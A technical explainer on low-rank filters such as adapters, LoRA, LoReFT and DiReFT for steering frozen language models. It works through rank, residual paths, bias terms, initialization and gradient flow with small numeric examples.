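# Low-rank filters for steering frozen language models: rank, residual connections, activation functions and bias terms

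## What an injected filter is and how it is trained

A low-rank filter is a small trained module that changes what a language model does without changing the model's own weights. It is inserted at a chosen point in the model, where it compresses the vector passing through to a handful of numbers, expands those back to the original size and passes the result on. Training adjusts only the compression and the expansion. Such modules are also called adapters, interventions or steering modules. They differ in how narrow the bottleneck is, whether the original vector also travels around it, whether a nonlinear function is applied inside it, and where constants are added.

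Researchers use these modules to save storage and to test how much information a task requires at a given point in the model. A company that serves one large model for a hundred tasks can store one copy of the model and a hundred small modules. If a module lets only eight numbers through at some point and the model still performs the task, eight numbers are enough at that point, given everything the later layers supply.

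### Hidden states, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts as a vector that the model looks up in a table, and a stack of layers then revises that vector. The vector at any stage is called the token's hidden state, written h. It has d entries, where d is 2,048 in Llama 3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, and 12,288 in GPT-3. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

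In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each layer (also called a block) has two sublayers. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP, or multilayer perceptron, processes each token by itself. Neither one replaces the hidden state. Each adds its output to it, so that a state x entering a block leaves in two steps, leaving aside some rescaling:

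u = x + Attention(x)

x′ = u + MLP(u)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Layers take their input from the stream through a linear map and add their output back to it; the stream itself does no processing.

The weights are the numbers in the matrices that define all these operations. Ordinary fine-tuning changes them, but in a frozen model they stay fixed while an added module is trained.

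### Rank

A matrix turns one vector into another, and its rank is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. A rank-one matrix can be built from two vectors, v for reading the state h and w for writing the output. It computes a single number, the dot product v·h, and outputs w multiplied by that number. With h = (2, 1, 4), v = (1, 0, 0) and w = (0, 0, 3), the dot product is 2 and the output is (0, 0, 6). Adding the original state h gives (2, 1, 10).

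A map of rank r is a sum of r such pairs. The reading vectors form the rows of the filter's encoder, an r × d matrix, and the writing vectors form the columns of its decoder, a d × r matrix. The bottleneck width r is only an upper bound on the filter's rank, since training may produce matrices whose product has lower rank.

### From adapters to edits of hidden states

The design goes back to bottleneck adapters. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, put two of them into each layer of BERT, an early transformer. Each adapter compressed a sublayer's output, applied a nonlinear function, expanded the result and added it to the adapter's input. The compressing and expanding maps both started near zero, so the adapter began as almost the identity; when it started too far from the identity, training could fail. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding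 tasks, adapters scored 80.0 against 80.4 for retraining the whole model, while training 3.6% as many parameters per task. Adapters slow the model down because they add steps that the hardware has to run one after another. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, measured forward passes 21% to 30% slower in GPT-2 medium when it handled one short input at a time. They proposed low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which drops the nonlinear function and places the low-rank pair of matrices beside an existing weight matrix instead of after it. Once training ends, an engineer can add the product of the two small matrices into the large one, and the adapted model runs as fast as a fully fine-tuned one. The same year He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, showed that adapters, LoRA and a third method, prefix tuning, all compute a vector and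 combine it with some hidden state. The methods differ in how they compute the vector, which hidden state they modify and how they combine the two.

Representation finetuning came out of interpretability research. To test whether a model stores a concept in some subspace of its hidden states, researchers run it on two inputs and transplant the values in that subspace from one run into the other. *ReFT* (2024) turned this test into a training method in which a learned linear function of the current hidden state supplies the new values, so no second input is needed. The main version is LoReFT, and DiReFT is a looser variant that trains faster. Later, in *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed the residual connection around the bottleneck to see what a task needs once everything else is gone. In *Weight Updates as Activation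 Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) kept that connection, put a filter after every block, and tried the bottleneck with and without SiLU, a smooth nonlinear function.

### The forms in one notation

Below, h is a column vector. E and D are the encoder and decoder of a filter that has no residual path, that is, no connection adding the original h to the filter's output. A and B are the encoder and decoder of a filter that has one. The shapes are the same in both cases. The encoder bias b is a learned constant of r numbers, c is a learned constant of d numbers, and s is an activation function, meaning a nonlinear function that acts on each of the r numbers separately. (Cho and colleagues and He and colleagues write states as rows, so their matrices appear in the opposite order.)

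| Form | New state | Does the original h get through whole? | Trained numbers at d = 2,048, r = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | h + c | Yes, shifted by a constant | 2,048 |
| Filter without a residual path | D(Eh + b) | No | 32,776 |
| Filter with a residual path | h + B(Ah + b) | Yes, plus a low-rank edit | 32,776 |
| Nonlinear bottleneck | h + B s(Ah + b) | Yes, plus a nonlinear edit | 32,776 |
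| LoReFT | h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh), with orthonormal rows in R | Only outside the r directions it overwrites | 32,776 |
| DiReFT | h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b) | Yes, plus a low-rank edit | 32,776 |
| LoRA | W₀x + BAx | The frozen product W₀x does | 32,768 for one square matrix |

DiReFT is the filter with a residual path under other letters: W₁ is A, and W₂ᵀ is B.

LoReFT uses a matrix R with orthonormal rows, which means that its r directions are perpendicular to one another and have length one. Rh is the state's position along those directions, and Wh + b is the learned position that replaces it. The module adds the difference between the two back to the state along the same directions. Multiplying the new state by R then gives exactly Wh + b, because the old position cancels, so the edit overwrites r coordinates and leaves the other d − r unchanged. LoReFT and DiReFT can still represent the same set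 of maps, because any decoder B factors into a matrix with orthonormal columns times a small r × r matrix, which the encoder and its bias can absorb. The orthonormality constraint can, however, change how training proceeds.

Unlike the other filters, LoRA attaches to a particular weight matrix W₀ rather than to the hidden state as such. It takes the matrix's input x and adds its own output to the matrix's output. (Hu and colleagues also multiply the added term by a constant, α/r, which reduces the need to retune when r changes.) *ReFT* points out that LoRA therefore cannot be applied to the residual stream, which has no weights. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes the same distinction in its classification of 382 methods from 138 papers. In that classification, LoRA changes the values of the network's existing weights, while adapters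 and ReFT first extend the network.

Adding a filter is sometimes equivalent to changing the model's weights. Suppose a linear filter with a residual path acts on every token directly after a weight matrix W₀. Ignoring the bias, its output is (I + BA)W₀x, where I is the identity matrix, so an engineer can multiply (I + BA)W₀ out into a single new matrix. This is generally impossible if the filter has a nonlinear function in its bottleneck or acts on the residual stream itself.

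Prefix tuning, which puts trained vectors in front of the inputs to attention, also falls between two rows of the table. He et al. show that it changes an attention head's output from h to (1 − λ)h + λΔh, which keeps the original output but scales it down. Here Δh is the computed edit and λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of attention that the trained vectors receive.

### Parameter counts

With d = 2,048 and r = 8, the encoder and decoder each have 8 × 2,048 = 16,384 parameters, for a total of 32,768. An encoder bias adds 8 more, and an output bias, a constant vector of d numbers added after the decoder, adds 2,048. The adapter of Houlsby and colleagues has both biases, and their formula for the total, 2dr + d + r where r is the bottleneck width, gives 34,824. An unrestricted linear map from 2,048 numbers to 2,048 would have 4,194,304 parameters, 128 times as many as the low-rank pair without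 biases.

Placing one filter after each of the sixteen blocks of Llama 3.2-1B brings the two maps to 524,288 numbers, about 0.04% of the model's roughly 1.2 billion parameters. Adila and colleagues report the same share for their rank-8 version. A steering vector after every block takes 32,768 numbers, as many as a single rank-8 filter at one layer. So "a few thousandths of a percent" may describe either constant vectors throughout the model or one input-dependent filter at a single layer.

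### Two different residual connections

The word "residual" refers to two separate things here. The model's residual stream carries each token's state from block to block, and it exists before a filter is added. The filter's residual path is a design choice inside the added module. A filter without this path can still sit in a model whose residual stream works normally. How much the missing path matters depends on where the filter is placed.

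Go back to the block above and write m for MLP(u), the output of the second sublayer. Put a filter without a residual path on m, before the addition. The block then outputs

u + D(Em + b).

The filter has replaced the MLP's contribution, but u goes through as before, by way of the model's own skip connection. Now move the same filter to the post-block position, after the addition. The output becomes

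D(E(u + m) + b),

and everything that reaches the next block from this token has passed through r numbers. Setting D to zero shows how far apart the two cases are. In the first, the block behaves as if it had no MLP, which a model can often survive at a single layer. In the second, the token's state is the zero vector.

The adapters of Houlsby and colleagues are in the first position and also have an internal skip connection. Their output before normalisation is u + m + B s(Am + b) + c. Removing the internal skip would remove the direct copy of m but keep u, so an experiment on such an adapter would reveal little about what happens when a filter on the full stream loses its residual path.

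Information can bypass the filter even in the post-block position, because attention in later layers can retrieve it from other tokens, whose states the filter did not change. Cho and colleagues filtered only the last token of the prompt and prevented this by blocking that token from attending to earlier tokens in all subsequent layers.

Published descriptions sometimes differ on where ReFT applies its edits. Adila and Cooper, in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, place them on the MLP output, before the skip connection rejoins. The 2026 paper by Adila and colleagues places them on the residual stream. The definition in *ReFT* supports the second reading, because the edit applies immediately after a layer's hidden states are computed, and the next layer receives the edited version.

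### One training step

Cho and colleagues trained their filters on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a phrase from a film review. In one of their prompts, the phrase is followed by "sentiment:" and the correct continuation is "positive".

The frozen model processes the prompt up to layer l, where the filter is inserted, and produces the hidden state h of the last token. The filter computes z = Eh + b, a vector of r numbers, and then h′ = Dz, a vector of d numbers like h. The remaining frozen layers process h′ as an ordinary hidden state and produce a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the correct token's probability. If "positive" received a probability of 0.02, the loss is about 3.9, and at 0.9 it would be about 0.1. For answers of several tokens, *ReFT* sums this loss over the answer, feeding in the correct earlier tokens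 each time.

Then comes the backward pass. It starts from the loss and applies the chain rule layer by layer, from the top of the model down, until it reaches the filter's output. What arrives there is a vector g of d numbers, which records how much the loss would change with a small change in each entry of h′. From g, three short products give the gradients for everything trainable:

- decoder: g zᵀ
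- encoder bias: Dᵀg
- encoder: (Dᵀg) hᵀ

An optimiser, usually Adam, completes the step by moving D, b and E a small distance against these gradients. Cho and colleagues averaged over 32 prompts per update and went through 2,048 prompts four times, for a total of 256 updates.

For a linear filter with a residual path, the formulas are the same, with A and B in place of E and D. A common initialization, used by Hu and colleagues, fills A with random numbers and sets B to zero, so the edit is zero and the model starts out unchanged. The gradient for A contains B, so it is zero at the first step, but the gradient for B is nonzero because z is nonzero. B therefore changes before A does. If A, B and b all started at zero, every gradient would be zero and the filter would never train. Without a residual path, a zero decoder is a poor starting point because it would erase the state.

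### Why freezing does not mean switching off gradients

Backpropagation passes g through every layer above the filter. At each layer, the chain rule multiplies g by the derivatives of the layer's output with respect to its input. These derivatives depend on the layer's weights, so frozen layers are still part of the gradient computation. Training neither computes the loss's derivatives with respect to the frozen weights nor updates those weights.

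The PyTorch library treats freezing a parameter separately from blocking gradients through the operations that use it, though the two are easy to confuse. Setting a parameter's `requires_grad` flag to false freezes it. According to PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics*, the library records an operation for the backward pass if at least one of its inputs requires a gradient. Below the filter, no input does, so PyTorch records nothing there and the backward pass goes no further down. Above the filter, the weights are frozen but the incoming state depends on the filter's trainable parameters, so PyTorch records every operation on that state, as training the filter requires.

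No-grad mode stops the library from recording any operations, regardless of the flags. If someone wraps the whole model in it because the model is frozen, the loss is no longer connected to the filter, and the backward pass fails with an error. The layers below the first filter can safely run in no-grad mode. Their final states can even be computed once per prompt and stored, since training never changes them. Evaluation mode is a separate setting that changes the behaviour of certain components such as dropout, which randomly silences parts of a network during training. Despite its name, it does not affect gradients.

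Freezing still saves a lot of memory, because Adam keeps running averages for each parameter it trains and none for frozen weights. Hu and colleagues found that LoRA cut the memory used to train GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes and made training about 25% faster. The backward pass only has to reach the lowest filter, so it goes through just a few layers for a single filter near the top of the model, but through nearly the entire network when there are filters after every block.

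## What rank and the residual path permit, by algebra

A linear filter with bottleneck width r and no residual path keeps at most r directions of the state. If the filter has a residual path, the whole state goes through, and the filter changes it according to r numbers. These limits follow from linear algebra, so they hold for any model, task or training method. Bias terms only add constants and do not affect them.

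### Keeping r directions or changing r directions

A filter without a residual path computes h′ = DEh. The encoder E takes r dot products with the state h, and the decoder D receives only those r numbers. Every output lies in the span of D's columns, which has at most r dimensions.

The filter maps two states to the same vector whenever their difference lies in the encoder's null space, the set of vectors that E maps to zero. Because E maps d dimensions to r, its null space has at least d − r dimensions. Later layers cannot recover the lost difference unless attention brings it back from another token.

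For a filter with a residual path, h′ = h + BAh, subtracting one output from another gives

h′₁ − h′₂ = (h₁ − h₂) + BA(h₁ − h₂).

If the two states have the same readings, the second term is zero and the filter preserves their difference in full. These differences make up the encoder's null space, which is exactly what a filter without the residual path removes.

A residual filter can still delete up to r independent directions. It maps a vector n to zero if n = −BAn, which makes n a combination of B's r columns. Most residual filters delete none, because the edit BAn has to cancel n exactly. For r = 1, with a reading vector v and a writing vector w, this requires v·w = −1. For larger r, it requires that the r × r matrix I + AB have no inverse, because n = −BAn implies that z = An satisfies z = −ABz. Training will rarely satisfy such a condition exactly, but it can nearly satisfy it, and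 the filter then shrinks a direction to a small fraction of its size. LoReFT deletes exactly r directions if its learned matrix W is zero, because it then overwrites r coordinates with constants.

| At d = 2,048 and r = 8 | Without a residual path | With a residual path |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the whole map from h to h′ | At most 8 | At least 2,040 |
| Independent directions deleted | At least 2,040 | At most 8 |
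| What the eight readings determine | The new state | The change to the state |
| Can it leave every state unchanged? | No | Yes, with B = 0 |

### Both cases in three dimensions

Take d = 3 and r = 1, with reading vector (1, 1, 0) and writing vector (2, 0, 1). The states (3, 1, 5) and (0, 4, −2) both give a reading of 4.

Without a residual path, both states become 4 × (2, 0, 1) = (8, 0, 4), and no later computation can distinguish them. With the path, the filter adds (8, 0, 4) to each state, giving (11, 1, 9) and (8, 4, 2), so their difference remains (3, −3, 7). The state (1, −1, 6) has a reading of zero, so it becomes the zero vector without the path and is unchanged with it.

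This residual filter deletes nothing, because v·w = 2. Changing the writing vector to (−1, 0, 0) makes v·w = −1, and the filter then maps a state (x, y, z) to (−y, y, z). This erases the value of x, so (3, 1, 5) and (9, 1, 5) both become (−1, 1, 5). The filter still preserves differences in y and z.

Exact collisions exist in the space as a whole, but a finite set of inputs may contain none. Even at r = 1, a thousand different states will almost always have a thousand different readings. Those readings all lie along one line, though, and states that were far apart may be very close together on it. The model can still do a task only if states that need different answers remain far enough apart for the later layers to separate them.

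### What it takes for one kind to imitate the other

A residual filter and a filter without the residual path give the same output for every state only if I + BA = DE, which means BA = DE − I. The rank of DE − I is d minus the number of linearly independent vectors that DE leaves unchanged. There are at most r such vectors, so BA needs a rank of at least d − r, which is 2,040 in the running example. Two factors of that width have 8,355,840 entries, about twice as many as an unrestricted 2,048 × 2,048 matrix.

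A required rank of d − r is the best case. In the three-dimensional example, the filter without the path doubles its own writing vector, from (2, 0, 1) to (4, 0, 2), and leaves only the zero vector unchanged, so DE − I has rank 3, the maximum. If the writing vector is halved to (1, 0, ½), DE leaves that vector unchanged and the required rank drops to 2, which is d − r. There is no particular reason for a trained filter to leave any nonzero vector exactly unchanged, so a filter with the path would usually need full rank to imitate it exactly.

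To reproduce I + BA, DE also needs rank at least d − r, because I + BA has at least that rank. When r is below d/2, no map belongs to both families.

These results concern identical outputs on every possible state. If a task's states all lie in a k-dimensional subspace, the lower bound for the residual filter falls to k − r. Two filters can also lead to the same answers while producing different states. The algebra therefore does not show that either kind of filter will be more accurate.

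A filter that removes a small amount of information needs a much smaller bottleneck if it has a residual path. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest edit, in mean squared distance, after which no linear classifier can detect a chosen concept in a state. The edit subtracts a low-rank term from the state. An affine map achieves this erasure if and only if its matrix sends to zero every direction in which the state covaries with the concept's labels. With 18 part-of-speech classes, there are at most 17 such directions, because the 18 labels always sum to one. In BERT, the edit lowered the rank of the states by 17. Iterative null-space projection, an older method that repeatedly trains a classifier and removes the directions it uses, lowered the rank by 360 over twenty rounds, and a classifier could still partly detect the concept. The version of BERT used has 768-dimensional states,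 so a filter without a residual path would need a bottleneck of 751 to make the *LEACE* edit.

The number of directions erased is a poor guide to their importance. Erasing part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69.

### How much of the rank a trained filter uses

The rank is at most the width r and can be lower, as Cho and colleagues note of their own filter. For example, if two rows of the encoder are parallel, their outputs are proportional, so the rank is at most r − 1.

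Rows in a trained matrix are rarely exactly parallel, so researchers use measures that change gradually. Every matrix stretches a set of perpendicular directions by factors called singular values, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) calculates an effective rank by squaring the singular values, scaling the squares to sum to one, and taking the exponential of the resulting distribution's entropy. Eight equal singular values give an effective rank of 8, while singular values of 3 and 1 give about 1.4.

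In one experiment, LoRA modules were trained on Qwen 3 8B, an open model from Alibaba, by reinforcement learning on hard mathematics problems. The mean effective rank was 4.7 at r = 8, 13.8 at r = 64 and 18.0 at r = 256, so it grew less than fourfold while the width r grew 32-fold. A higher effective rank did not always mean a better model, since accuracy was 73.1% at r = 64 but 2.3% at r = 256, where training had collapsed.

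Part of this underuse may come from LoRA's multiplier, α/r. Kazakov and Javat kept α at 32 throughout, so the multiplier shrank as r grew. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared two settings of α on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, using a closely related measure. At r = 768, the effective rank stayed below 50 with α fixed at 8 and above 100 with α = 2r. With full fine-tuning, it exceeded 400.

In *PoLAR*, Lion, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the stable rank of LoRA updates, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. After LoRA training at r = 32 on Llama-2-7B, one layer's update had a stable rank of 1.06, so nearly all of it lay along a single direction. They then rebuilt the module from two matrices with orthonormal columns and an unconstrained r × r matrix between them, which raised that layer's stable rank to 5.49.

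All these measurements are of weight updates. Injected filters have the same upper limit on rank, but they could use more or less of it than weight updates do, and the effect of using less depends on the residual path. A residual filter with BA close to rank one changes the state mainly along one direction and passes on the rest, while a filter without a residual path reduces the state to little more than a position on a line if DE is close to rank one.

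Khazem (2026), in *AdapterTune*, analyses how the error falls as r grows. The adapters in this work sit after the blocks of frozen vision transformers, which classify images, and they have a residual path. Suppose that the ideal edit for a new task is Δh for some matrix Δ with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and that no state is longer than M. The best edit of rank r keeps the r largest singular values and drops the others, and its mean squared error is at most

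M² × (σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + σ²_d).

If the singular values fall off as 1/i, the square root of this bound falls roughly as 1/√r, so halving the error takes four times the rank. The result covers only a linear approximation of Khazem's adapters, which have a smooth nonlinear function in the bottleneck. It also assumes that Δ has few large singular values. With the smaller models, full fine-tuning beat the adapters by 1.2 to 4.6 points on photographs of house numbers and of food, which Khazem attributes to a failure of that assumption.

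A filter without a residual path has to approximate I + Δ rather than Δ alone. The identity matrix has d singular values, all equal to one, so by the same theorem, even if the task requires no edit (Δ = 0), the dropped terms add up to 2,040 at r = 8 and 1,984 at r = 64. Real states vary more in some directions than in others, so a well-chosen bottleneck does better than these figures suggest. But a narrow filter of this kind still reproduces a state poorly, and it can succeed only where the later layers need just a small part of that state.

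### Rank does not limit the size of the change

Multiplying B by 100 makes every edit 100 times as long and leaves the rank as it was. Zou and Donz (2026), in *LARC*, state the limit that does apply:

‖h′ − h‖ ≤ ‖B‖ ‖A‖ ‖h‖,

where the norm of a matrix is its largest singular value. The rank does not appear in it. Keeping edits small takes a separate measure, such as a penalty on the size of the factors.

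A large edit can also undo much of what the residual path preserves. In the earlier example, multiplying the writing vector by 100 turns the states (3, 1, 5) and (0, 4, −2) into (803, 1, 405) and (800, 4, 398). Their difference is still (3, −3, 7), but a transformer rescales the state to a standard size before each sublayer. Scaled to length one, the two states are nearly identical, at about (0.893, 0.001, 0.450) and (0.895, 0.004, 0.445). The information that distinguishes them is still there in principle, but the next sublayer receives very little of it. A rank-one residual filter can therefore nearly wipe out the state, even though it deletes no direction.

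Zou and Donz point out that the difference between two rank-r edits can have rank 2r, so after training, a rank-4 filter can differ from its starting point by a matrix of rank 8. The filter's rank also doesn't limit the rank of its effect on the model's output, because the nonlinear layers above the filter can turn a shift along one direction into changes in almost any direction.

Their own filter has rank 4 and 12,288 trained numbers, and it acts on states of width 1,536 just before the first layer of MiniCPM5-1B-SFT, a frozen model with about a billion parameters. When the model had to choose among four candidate programs, two gradient steps on the programs' test results cut its expected error by 24.65 or 36.65 percentage points, depending on how the starting values had been trained. But simply picking the candidate that did best on the tests left an error of only 0.78%. In a replay of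 automated software-build jobs, keeping such updates from job to job raised the prediction loss from 0.1274 to 0.1808. Even with so few trained numbers, an update could do immediate harm. The first update for one of the two software projects increased the loss on the batch that produced it in all three runs, in one of them from 0.51 to 3.01.

### Starting as the identity

When a residual filter starts as the identity, with B = 0 and a random A, only B moves in the first step. To see where that step leads, write C = BA and let G be the d × d matrix of derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of C. For a single token, G = g hᵀ, where g is the gradient that arrives at the filter's output. In this notation the gradients are G Aᵀ for B and Bᵀ G for A. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η leaves A at its starting value A₀ and produces

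B₁ = −η G A₀ᵀ, and so C₁ = −η G A₀ᵀ A₀.

An unrestricted d × d matrix would move by −ηG in its first step. The filter's first step is −ηG multiplied by A₀ᵀA₀, which keeps only the r directions spanned by the rows of A₀, so a state orthogonal to all those rows is unaffected at first. If the entries of A₀ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², then A₀ᵀA₀ is rσ²I on average, and the average first step is −ηrσ²G, which points the same way as the unrestricted step. With the rank of 4 and the σ of 0.02 that Zou and Donz use, it is 0.0016 times as long. Adam rescales each entry of the gradient, so its first step has a different size.

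In three dimensions, let h = (3, 1, 5), A₀ = (1, 1, 0), g = (0.5, 0, −1) and η = 0.1. The reading is 4, the gradient for B is 4g = (2, 0, −4), and the first step moves B to (−0.2, 0, 0.4). The filter now adds 4 × (−0.2, 0, 0.4) = (−0.8, 0, 1.6) to this state. To first order, this changes the loss by the dot product of g and the edit, −2. At the second step, A also has a nonzero gradient. If g is roughly unchanged, Bᵀg is −0.5, the gradient for A is −0.5 × (3, 1, 5), and A moves to (1.15, 1.05, 0.25), so the reading now also depends on the third coordinate of the state.

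Training stalls if both factors start at zero. Moving each by a small amount ε changes their product by only about ε², so the loss has zero gradient there. *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (Hayou, Ghosh and Yu, 2024) describes this point as a saddle where no learning occurs. Adam does not help, because rescaling a zero gradient still gives zero.

One factor must therefore be nonzero. Setting A to zero and B to random values also makes the filter start as the identity. Hayou and colleagues compared the two options for LoRA, both in experiments and in the theoretical limit of a very wide model. A random A with B = 0 allowed larger learning rates and gave better results on average. In their analysis, a random A lets the readings grow large while the output stays moderate. A random B requires a lower learning rate to keep the output stable, which leaves B undertrained.

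### How close to the identity the start has to be

Houlsby and colleagues tested this on BERT in 2019. They drew the adapter weights from normal distributions with standard deviations from 10⁻⁷ to 1 and trained on two tasks, MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical). Performance was steady for standard deviations below 10⁻² and fell when the starting weights were too large, more so on CoLA. Even 10⁻⁷ worked, although both factors are then almost zero. Adam probably helped, since it enlarges small gradients as long as they are not exactly zero. The adapter's output bias can also learn from the first step, however small the factors are.

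Khazem compared an exact identity start with a near-identity one. In the exact version, the decoder and the output bias were zero and the encoder was random. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, this version reached a mean accuracy of 97.61% across three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The near-identity version used small random values with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁴ and reached 97.59%, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The means are nearly equal, and three runs are too few to say much about the difference in spread. Both versions also start well within the range that Houlsby and colleagues found safe, so we can't tell from this comparison how much a worse start would lower accuracy.

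More recent work on LoRA treats the exact identity start as optional. According to *Beyond Zero Initialization* (2025), giving both factors nonzero starting values makes training less sensitive to a learning rate that is too low, and fine-tuning corrects the noise this initially adds to the model. *Stable-LoRA* (2026) finds that the random A₀ in the usual scheme gets training started but also makes it less stable, and proposes shrinking A during training.

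Without a residual path, a filter cannot start as the identity when r is below d, because the identity has rank d and DE has rank at most r. The nearest equivalent is a projection, where E has orthonormal rows and D = Eᵀ, which leaves r directions unchanged and removes the others. If those directions are random, the projection keeps on average r/d of a state's squared length, or 0.4% at r = 8 and d = 2,048. Choosing the directions in which the states vary most would keep more.

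A residual filter that starts as the identity leaves the model unchanged, so the gradient g initially describes how to improve the original model. Without the residual path, the layers above receive a state that has lost most of its content, and g describes how to improve the output of this degraded model. Training then has to restore what the task needs before it can improve on the original.

### Equal products can learn differently

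The model's output depends only on the product BA, and many pairs of factors have the same product. Doubling A and halving B, for example, changes nothing in the forward pass. It does change what training does next. Multiplying out one step of gradient descent on both factors gives

new BA = BA − η(BBᵀG + GAᵀA) + η²GAᵀBᵀG.

Multiplying A by a number c and dividing B by c shrinks the term BBᵀG by a factor of c² and grows the term GAᵀA by the same factor. Zou and Donz show the effect with single numbers in place of matrices. The loss equals the product, so G = 1. One filter starts at A = 1, B = 0 and another at A = 2, B = 0, so both products are zero. After one step with learning rate η, the products are −η and −4η. Likewise, doubling a full-sized filter's random initial encoder has the same effect on its first step as quadrupling the learning rate.

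This is why LoReFT and DiReFT can represent the same maps and still train differently. *PoLAR* uses this freedom to choose factors that spread the edit over more directions. *ODELoRA* (2026) treats training's dependence on the factors as a defect of ordinary LoRA, which updates A and B separately and can therefore stray far from the path of full fine-tuning.

The product BA is enough to run a saved filter, but resuming training from the same point requires both factors and the running averages that Adam keeps for them.

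## What bias terms and activation functions add, by algebra

In a linear filter, a bias term adds the same vector to every state. An encoder bias can add only vectors that the decoder can produce, while an output bias can add any vector. If the bottleneck has an activation function, the encoder bias instead helps determine which states the filter edits.

### Which constants each bias can add

Multiplying out a linear filter with a residual path and both biases gives

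h + B(Ah + b) + c = h + BAh + (Bb + c).

The encoder bias b contributes Bb, a combination of the decoder's r columns. Without the residual path, the constant is Db + c, and Db is also a combination of the decoder's columns. In the earlier three-dimensional example, where the writing vector was (2, 0, 1), an encoder bias of 3 adds (6, 0, 3) to every state. No encoder bias can shift the second coordinate, but an output bias of (0, 1, 0) does.

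In a linear filter with decoder B and output bias c, an encoder bias b is redundant, because a filter with no encoder bias and an output bias of Bb + c computes the same function. The two filters can still train differently. Under gradient descent with learning rate η, c changes by −ηg and b by −ηBᵀg, where g is the gradient at the filter's output. Ignoring the change in B, the total constant Bb + c changes by −η(g + BBᵀg), so it moves faster in directions the decoder already writes.

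Because the decoder's columns are learned, one of them can serve as a constant. If one row of A is zero and the matching entry of b is 1, the filter adds the matching column of B to every state. A filter of width r + 1 with only an encoder bias can therefore represent any filter of width r with an output bias. At r = 8 without an output bias, the filter can have eight readings and a constant confined to the span of their decoder columns, or seven readings and a constant that points in any direction.

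### Degrees of freedom in LoReFT

LoReFT and DiReFT have an encoder bias and no output bias, as the two formulas in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) show side by side. Multiplied out, LoReFT computes

(I + Rᵀ(W − R))h + Rᵀb,

so its constant lies in the same r directions that it overwrites. In *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Li and colleagues work out how much freedom this costs. They place the matrix and the constant of the edit next to each other in a single d × (d + 1) matrix, which for LoReFT has rank at most r. The matrices of that kind form a set with r(2d + 1 − r) dimensions, meaning that small changes in the parameters can change the function in that many independent ways. At d = 6 and r = 2 the formula gives 22. A low-rank edit with a free bias has 26, and a numerical check gave the same two figures. The gap is d − r = 4, one for each direction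 that the decoder cannot write.

The number of trained parameters is a different quantity, because many pairs of factors have the same product. The same counting gives all four linear cases:

| Linear filter at d = 6, r = 2 | Trained numbers | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 24 | 20 |
| Encoder bias only | 26 | 22 |
| Output bias only | 30 | 26 |
| Both biases | 32 | 26 |

At d = 2,048 and r = 8, the filter has 32,712 degrees of freedom with an encoder bias and 34,752 with an output bias. Despite the difference of 2,040, the filter adds only one constant vector in either case, and a single extra column in the decoder could supply it.

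### Removing a direction: to zero or to its mean

A residual filter can delete a state's coordinate along a unit vector v by subtracting v(v·h), which sets the coordinate to zero. But a coordinate's average is often far from zero. If it averages 10 and nearly always lies between 8 and 12, then zero is a value that the later layers have hardly ever received. The filter can instead subtract

v(v·h − v·μ),

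where μ is the average state. Every state then has the coordinate v·μ, which here is 10. The deletion is just as complete, since the coordinate no longer depends on the input.

An encoder bias is enough to add the constant v(v·μ), because the constant points along v and the filter already writes in that direction. More generally, for any A and B, setting b = −Aμ turns the filter into h + BA(h − μ), which measures the state relative to the average state instead of the zero vector. In LoReFT with W = 0, setting b = Rμ resets r coordinates to their averages, and setting b = 0 resets them to zero.

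A filter without a residual path keeps r directions and discards the rest. Let P = DE be a projection onto the directions it keeps. To set the others to their averages, the filter has to compute

Ph + (I − P)μ.

The constant (I − P)μ is the discarded part of the average state, and the decoder cannot write any of it, because its columns span only the kept directions. An encoder bias is therefore no help. An output bias of (I − P)μ does the job, and without one the filter sets every discarded direction to zero. (The only way around this is to give up one of the r readings and use its column for the constant.)

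With an average state of (10, 2, −4), the state (12, 3, −5) becomes:

| Filter | New state |
|---|---|
| Residual path, deletes the first coordinate, no bias | (0, 3, −5) |
| The same with an encoder bias | (10, 3, −5) |
| No residual path, keeps the first coordinate, no output bias | (12, 0, 0) |
| The same with the output bias (0, 2, −4) | (12, 2, −4) |

The missing constant matters far more without the residual path. At d = 2,048 and r = 8, a residual filter that sets deleted directions to zero gets at most 8 directions wrong, while a filter without the residual path gets 2,040 wrong.

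### Affine erasure

An affine map is a matrix followed by the addition of a constant. *LEACE* includes a short proof of which constant disturbs the states least. For any matrix P and constant c, the mean squared change splits into two parts:

E‖Ph + c − h‖² = E‖(P − I)(h − μ)‖² + ‖Pμ + c − μ‖².

The constant appears only in the second part, which is zero when c = μ − Pμ, so the best constant leaves the average state unchanged. This holds for any matrix P, including P = DE, which gives a filter without a residual path. If a coordinate has mean 10 and variance 1, setting it to zero gives a mean squared change of 101, while setting it to its mean gives 1.

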